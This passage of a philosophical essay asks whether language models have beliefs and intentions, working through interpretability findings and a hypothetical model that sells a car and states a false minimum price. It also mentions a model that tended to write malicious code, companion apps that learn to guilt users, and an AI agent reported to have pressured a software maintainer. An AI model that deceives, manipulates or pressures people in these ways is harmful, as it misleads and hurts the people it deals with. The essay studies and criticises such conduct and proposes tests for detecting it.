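A more recent study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), found something in language models that might coordinate their many mechanisms. The study starts from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run in the human brain without our awareness, and that a small part of their results enters a shared workspace that other processes can use. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts a plan to go shopping, which we can describe and change, with the brain's constant adjustments to our posture.

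To look for something similar in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer. For layer ℓ, it calculates the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the activity at the final layer for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied texts. If a direction in the activity tends to make the model more likely to say "basket", now or later, the lens labels it "basket". Averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to say, and not just a word that one particular text calls for.

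In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its output contained only the count, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

Gurnee and colleagues claim that these representations have five properties in common with information that people can consciously access. The model can report them, bring them up on request, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and they make up only a small part of its activity. The model's ability to report them is partly a product of the method, since the lens picks out activity that leads to words. The other four properties are the real finding, and interventions support them. When these representations were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences,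 but struggled with more complex reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and they don't claim that it has the full structure the theory describes in the brain. They found no obviously separate specialised processors, and information passes through the network once for each token instead of circulating. The lens is approximate, and its basic form detects only concepts that fit in a single token.

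Anthropic, which makes the model, also produced the study, though readings from the lens are available for open models too. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They wrote the commentary after several exchanges with one of the study's researchers, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Their outside scrutiny was useful, but it is not an independent replication.

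The lens could help explain why models often describe a belief correctly and then fail to act on it. A tester could tell a model the Sally story and ask it to write Sally a note about something else, such as dinner. If "basket" appeared in the lens while the model wrote Sally's name, the model would have her belief available without being asked about it. The tester could then replace "basket" with "box" in the model's internal activity and see whether the model stopped warning her that the marble had moved.

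### What this means for Floridi's argument

Floridi starts from the claim that language models work statistically on the form of text, not its meaning. If he means that a model only tracks which words tend to occur together, the experiments are strong evidence against him. Word co-occurrence doesn't explain why a model answers "beer" when researchers insert the internal marker for "first drink" into its activations. His comparison with autocomplete is misleading for the same reason.

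But he can also mean that a model has no access to what the words are about. The findings don't refute that claim, and the lookbacks illustrate it. An ordering ID records that coffee was the second drink in the story, but nothing about what coffee is. Searle's man in the Chinese Room could carry out all five steps by hand without learning that the story was about drinks. In Floridi's jigsaw analogy, the network would still be sorting white pieces by shape, though with a better method than he supposed.

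Someone who thinks models understand could reply that people can also work out what Carla believes without using their knowledge of coffee, since they would reason the same way about a drink they had never heard of. If the meaning of "believes" is its role in inference, a mechanism that connects seeing with believing has captured part of that meaning.

The findings also weaken Floridi's comparison with a dishwasher, because nobody at Meta designed the lookbacks, and researchers found them only after training. Floridi can still say that people supplied the text and the training method, but explaining a model's success requires both the envelope around it and the procedures that training produced inside it.

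His claim that AI systems have no intentions is harder to test in this way. The studies of Noor and Bob concern what a model represents about other people, and Prakash and colleagues warn readers not to take their results as evidence of sentience or moral agency. The closest evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who used the lens on a model that tended to write malicious code and found the words "secretly" and "trick". The model evidently represented trickery as it worked, but a model can do that without intending to trick anyone, as it presumably does when it reads a detective story.

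## Should a model's social behaviour be described in terms of beliefs and intentions?

Suppose the owner of a used car has a language model sell it for her online. She instructs the model to write like a tough dealer and get as much money as it can, with an asking price of £5,000 and a lowest acceptable price of £4,000. A buyer asks what the lowest price is, and the model writes that it can't go below £4,600. If a human salesman wrote this, we would say he was lying, because he knew the real figure, believed the buyer didn't, and intended to conceal it. Philosophers have given at least four answers to whether we should say the same about the model.

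### Borrowed words

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, distrust descriptions of a model's behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions because of where AI got its vocabulary. A new discipline borrows many of its technical terms from neighbouring ones. They compare this to Carl Schmitt's observation that modern political concepts have theological roots. AI borrowed from psychology and neuroscience, and came to describe computers as brains with psychological properties. Those sciences borrowed from computing in turn, and now describe brains as biological computers. Floridi and Nobre argue that this borrowing leads to confusion and damaging assumptions, as well as adding metaphors.

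Some borrowed words are harmless. "Attention" in a language model is the name of an operation with an exact definition, and engineers don't infer from the name that a network pays attention as a person does. "Lie" is riskier because it has no technical definition here, so readers will assume the everyday one, which includes knowledge and intent. Borrowing in both directions can also make two things look more alike than anyone has shown them to be, as when neuroscientists call a person's belief stored information and engineers call a model's stored information a belief.

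Floridi and Nobre are optimistic that technical meanings will correct themselves as knowledge grows. Floridi's own word "agent" is also borrowed, and he can defend it because he and Sanders defined it. Someone could likewise define "belief" for language models. The warning about borrowed words is therefore a good reason to define them, but we can't use it to decide which ones to avoid.

### Playing the dealer

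Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest a way to keep everyday words such as "knows" and "wants". On their account, the model is playing a dealer who knows the lowest price and wants to hide it, and the knowledge and the wish belong to the character. The model can continue a conversation as such a character would because its training text contains many novels, screenplays and interviews.

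Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model may only make each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have chosen one at the start.

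The same test would work on the car sale. If the owner had given no lowest price and the model claimed to have one in mind, it might reveal £4,200 on one attempt and £4,500 on another, which would show that it had no fixed price to conceal. In the original case, the instructions give the model a fixed figure of £4,000. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a model could commit itself to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Many current models can do this because they write out their reasoning before they answer.

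Repeated answers also help to distinguish three kinds of false statement:

- A model that is making something up will give widely different answers when it answers again.
- A model with wrong information in its weights will keep giving the same wrong answer. Shanahan and colleagues imagine one whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which therefore names France as the champions.
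- A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent with any one listener, but what it says will depend on what that listener knows. A dishonest dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester could expose the dealer by playing both buyers.

The test for whether a model is making things up works only if the tester samples with some randomness or rewords the question. Otherwise, even an invented answer will be the same every time.

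Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, philosophers who think that models literally have beliefs, object that role-play is itself a complicated mental act. An actor intends to play a part and believes that a certain line suits it, so describing a model as role-playing credits it with more psychology. Shanahan and colleagues can answer that they meant role-play as a metaphor, and that they deny that the system producing the characters has any beliefs or goals. But a metaphor doesn't explain how the model chooses its lies. If the false price depends on what the buyer knows, the network must carry information about what he knows, whether we attribute the belief to the model or to the dealer.

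Shanahan and colleagues developed their account for models trained only to predict text. They say that further training may make the distinction between the system and its characters less clear. This limitation is important because companies now train their chatbots to be the same helpful assistant in most conversations.

In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he never meant to say what models really are. When he writes that a model doesn't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for it, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. In his view, the word fits best when someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water and changes what they say as a result. A plain chatbot can't go and look, but the word becomes more appropriate as engineers add images, then tools, then a body.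 By this standard, "believes" suits a car-selling model better if it can open the service records, find that the brakes failed an inspection and correct the advert.

### Prediction as the test

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises Dennett's "intentional stance" as treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because that is the most effective way to predict and explain what it does. A chess player does this when she asks what the computer is trying to achieve with its bishop. She could in principle work through the program instead, but that would take much longer than the game.

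Interpretationists, including Dennett, think that a system has beliefs and desires as long as attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes a more exact definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. To believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true.

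Claiming a minimum of £4,600 tends to raise the price only if the buyer doesn't know about the £4,000. The model's reply therefore fits wanting a high price and believing the buyer doesn't know, but it also fits wanting to get rid of the buyer and believing he can't afford £4,600. An interpretationist can't tell which is right from a single reply, and so needs to see what the model does in many situations.

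Describing a language model in terms of beliefs is worthwhile only when it predicts something that a simpler description misses. A thermostat does not meet this condition. Saying that it wants the room to be warm does predict its behaviour, but a rule about temperature predicts it equally well and is no harder to use.

### From good answers to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, drop the "as if". They argue roughly as follows.

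1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
3. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
4. ChatGPT therefore has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", a conclusion they call the Whole Hog Thesis. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that most people in the debate argue about particular mental capacities, while Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT has nearly all of them. They leave out consciousness, which they consider too hard and too poorly defined.

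To support the first step, Cappelen and Dever argue that people mean it literally when they say that a model answered them. Someone who says that her printer hates her will take it back if a friend asks whether it really does. If she says that Claude found a mistake in her essay and the friend asks whether it really did, she will tell him what the mistake was. They also deny that users are playing make-believe, since people can stop such a game or change its rules. Nobody decides that today Claude's sentence about Madrid will count as a question about films.

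These arguments show that people are sincere, though they could still be mistaken. Cappelen and Dever think it matters that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with Eliza but lasts with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Cappelen and Dever can answer that they need only some evidence, not proof, and that we use the same kind of observation to credit other people with minds.

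The steps from answers to beliefs and intentions have a more serious problem. Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list of stored conversations, would answer questions reliably for an hour. If, as Cappelen and Dever say, their conclusions don't depend on how ChatGPT works inside, it is hard to see why Block's machine wouldn't have beliefs and intentions too. They can avoid this result because they treat the steps as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could defeat, and the stored list would be such evidence. But then their argument does depend on how a language model works.

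Goldstein and Levinstein examine the internal states of language models to see whether they meet the conditions set by existing theories of mind. They first ask whether models have internal representations of the world, and conclude that the evidence for them is strong. The relevant states carry information, affect the output, support reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from training, which is a selective process. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT's record of the board.

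Goldstein and Levinstein then ask whether models have the stable dispositions to act that they consider necessary for beliefs and desires, and they leave the question open. A model could represent both the £4,000 and the buyer's ignorance of it without wanting anything. Some of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In a study by Mei and colleagues, an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously been the player who accepts or refuses. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that models can reason strategically about other players. The earlier role might instead have changed the model's text without giving it any plan.

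They find coding agents more impressive, since these often write a plan, follow it and revise it when a test fails. Their three reservations are that a user sets the agent's goal, that each session starts without memories of the last, and that several sources (training, hidden instructions and the user's request) shape the behaviour without a clear order of priority. The first is weak, because a human dealer may also be selling somebody else's car. The lack of memory isn't decisive either, because a person who will forget a negotiation by tomorrow still has beliefs during it, and a harness can let the agent keep notes between sessions.

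The competing influences are a bigger problem. If a trivial change of wording makes the model reveal the £4,000, it is hard to say that the model wanted to hide it. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the changes. The second proposal is hard to test unless someone specifies in advance who the model is trying to please and what would please them, since in the car sale both the owner and the buyer give the model text to respond to.

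*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that beliefs are easier to attribute to agents that store information and plans in ordinary language. It uses the philosopher David Lewis's version of functionalism, in which beliefs are whatever states fit our everyday assumptions about belief, such as that people act on their beliefs to get what they want. If the car-selling model keeps a note saying "the buyer doesn't know our minimum" and checks it before each message, the note does much of what those assumptions require.

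### Three descriptions of one sale

In mechanical terms, the owner's instructions and the buyer's question changed the numbers in the network, which then gave "£4,600" a high probability. This description is true whether or not the model also has beliefs and intentions. The complete calculation would predict every reply, but nobody can do it without running the model, and it doesn't tell us which changes to the situation matter. A usable prediction needs a simpler mechanical hypothesis, such as that sellers in the training text seldom reveal their lowest price, so the model follows any question about it with a higher figure.

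The table compares what to expect under this hypothesis, the role-play description and the belief-desire description. Each row changes one thing about the original sale.

| Change | Simple pattern | Role-play | Beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: the owner must sell today at any price from £4,000 | Still gives a higher figure | Still haggles, since a tough dealer would | Gives the real figure quickly, since hiding it no longer helps |
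| Persona: the model writes as a scrupulously honest friend of the owner | Still gives a higher figure | Declines to say, or tells the truth | Still hides the £4,000, since the goal and the buyer's ignorance are the same |
| Knowledge: the buyer says he has seen the £4,000 in the owner's notes | Still gives a higher figure | Drops the claim, as a competent dealer would | Drops the claim, since it can no longer work |

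Changing what the buyer knows can rule out the simple pattern, but it can't show whether the belief belongs to the model or only to its character. Changing the goal or the persona is more informative. If the model hid the price under dozens of personas, and stopped whenever hiding it no longer served the goal, it would be natural to say that the model itself was pursuing a high price. If its honesty changed with every persona, role-play would be the better description.

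Both descriptions can be adjusted to fit the results. Someone who attributes beliefs and desires to the model could say that the honest persona gave it a new desire to be honest, and would then make the same prediction as someone who describes the model as role-playing. That explanation is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation produces a separate agent. Researchers should therefore write down what each description predicts before they run the experiment.

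They could also turn the sale into a false-belief task. Suppose the owner lowered her minimum from £4,300 to £4,000 this morning, but the buyer saw yesterday's notes and still believes she won't take less than £4,300. A model that can use his belief would confirm that figure and gain the owner £300. The same claim would fail with a buyer who had seen today's notes. If the model gave the two buyers different answers, and changing its internal record of which notes a buyer had read also changed its answer, we would have good evidence that it was acting on a representation of the buyer's belief.

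### People who rely on models

The buyer who pays £600 too much has lost the money whichever of these descriptions we use. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that someone deceived by a model into sending money to a real bank account would get little comfort from hearing that it was only playing a role. Fenoglio holds that responsibility stays with the people who deploy models, because models can't take on commitments. The owner and the company that supplied the model can't excuse the lie by saying that the model decided to tell it.

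Some risks do depend on how well a model understands people. If a woman asks how to tell her father that she won't be home for Christmas, a model will probably give sensible suggestions, because the situation is so common. If she adds that he has recently begun to confuse her with her sister, good advice has to account for what he will understand and remember. A model that relies on the usual pattern may miss this, and she may trust it anyway because its advice was good in ordinary cases. The danger is greater in therapy, because a client may say he is fine when he isn't, and may be in no state to notice that the reply is wrong.

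A common danger with companion chatbots is false trust. A lonely man may believe that his chatbot worries about him between conversations. He is probably wrong, even if models can have beliefs, because the model computes nothing about him between conversations unless a program runs it. He may also be wrong about what it remembers. Lin cites studies in which users misunderstood what the different kinds of memory in these products store and reuse. People who confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist need to know where the product keeps their words, who can read them, and whether the company will use them for training. They can find this out without settling whether the chatbot understands them. But if they want to be understood by someone who has felt what they feel, experiential understanding matters, and nobody can promise them that a chatbot has it.

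A model could manipulate people or cause harm with or without understanding. Understanding people better could make it better at manipulating them, and the persuasion results suggest that models can already influence people, even though what they understand remains unsettled. If a company rewards its companion app for keeping people in conversation, the app may learn to make them feel guilty about leaving. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer. Such pressure can do harm whether or not there is an intention behind it.

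These risks call for different precautions. If the danger is poor understanding, developers should test unusual cases and have a qualified person check important advice. Restricting what a system can do and what its makers may reward it for helps more against manipulation and harmful action. Better scores on theory-of-mind tests could be a reason to tighten those restrictions.

### Humanising and dismissing

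Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. They suggest that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer, in which case a notice saying "this is an AI" won't be enough to prevent it. They list twenty-one risks of describing and treating AI as human, in five groups: risks to what people know, their feelings, their control over their own decisions, moral norms, and society and its institutions.

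Lin cites several kinds of evidence that such descriptions matter. In nationally representative studies, the public's metaphors for AI affected trust and adoption, and people increasingly saw AI as humanlike. In user studies, humanlike features of an interface changed how people judged accuracy and risk. Computer scientists have also come to use more humanlike language in their papers, and news coverage has amplified it. This is good evidence that presentation affects people's judgements, but not necessarily for the worse. A chatbot's name or voice may also affect people differently from a newspaper's claim that a model "knows" something.

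Cappelen and Dever describe the opposite mistake, a common fallacy in which a sceptic shows that a model predicts text and concludes that it is just a text-predictor. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. They add that errors don't prove the absence of a mind, since children often make things up and give irrelevant answers. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical views build in assumptions about human beings. A definition based on people may exclude a model before anyone has examined what it can do.

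Lin finds the dismissive mistake in publishers' rules for authors. The Association for Psychological Science warns that models can produce "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" content. Lin objects that this wording presents linguistic and scientific plausibility as opposites and overlooks systems that search for sources and check their claims. The same mistake could be dangerous in safety testing. A tester who thinks a model only completes sentences has little reason to check whether it tells each buyer a different lie, and might let it handle negotiations she would never give to someone known to lie.

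### How to word a finding

Lin advises writers to describe what a model can do in functional terms. Some more specific rules follow from the evidence on social cognition.

- Name the whole system, including the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and memory, and the sampling rule.
- Report the behaviour before interpreting it. "The model gave a minimum £600 above the real one" is better than "the model lied".
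- Say what made the behaviour change. If the model gave a false price only when it wrote as a tough dealer, the persona belongs in the same sentence as the result.
- Keep "represents" for cases where researchers found the information inside the network and changed the output by altering it. A correct answer alone supports "predicted" or "identified".
- Use "believes", "wants" or "intends" when that description predicted something that a simpler one missed, and say whether the word means anything more than that.
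- Leave out "just" and "merely" unless the simple mechanism explains the successes as well as the failures.
- Give people's results on the same task, and use the same word for the same mistake.
- Say who set the goal.

Suppose researchers ran the imaginary car sale as a real experiment, told the model to play a tough dealer and get the highest price, and found that it gave buyers a false minimum price unless they had already seen the real one. That description would be more accurate than a newspaper report that AI lies to get a better deal.
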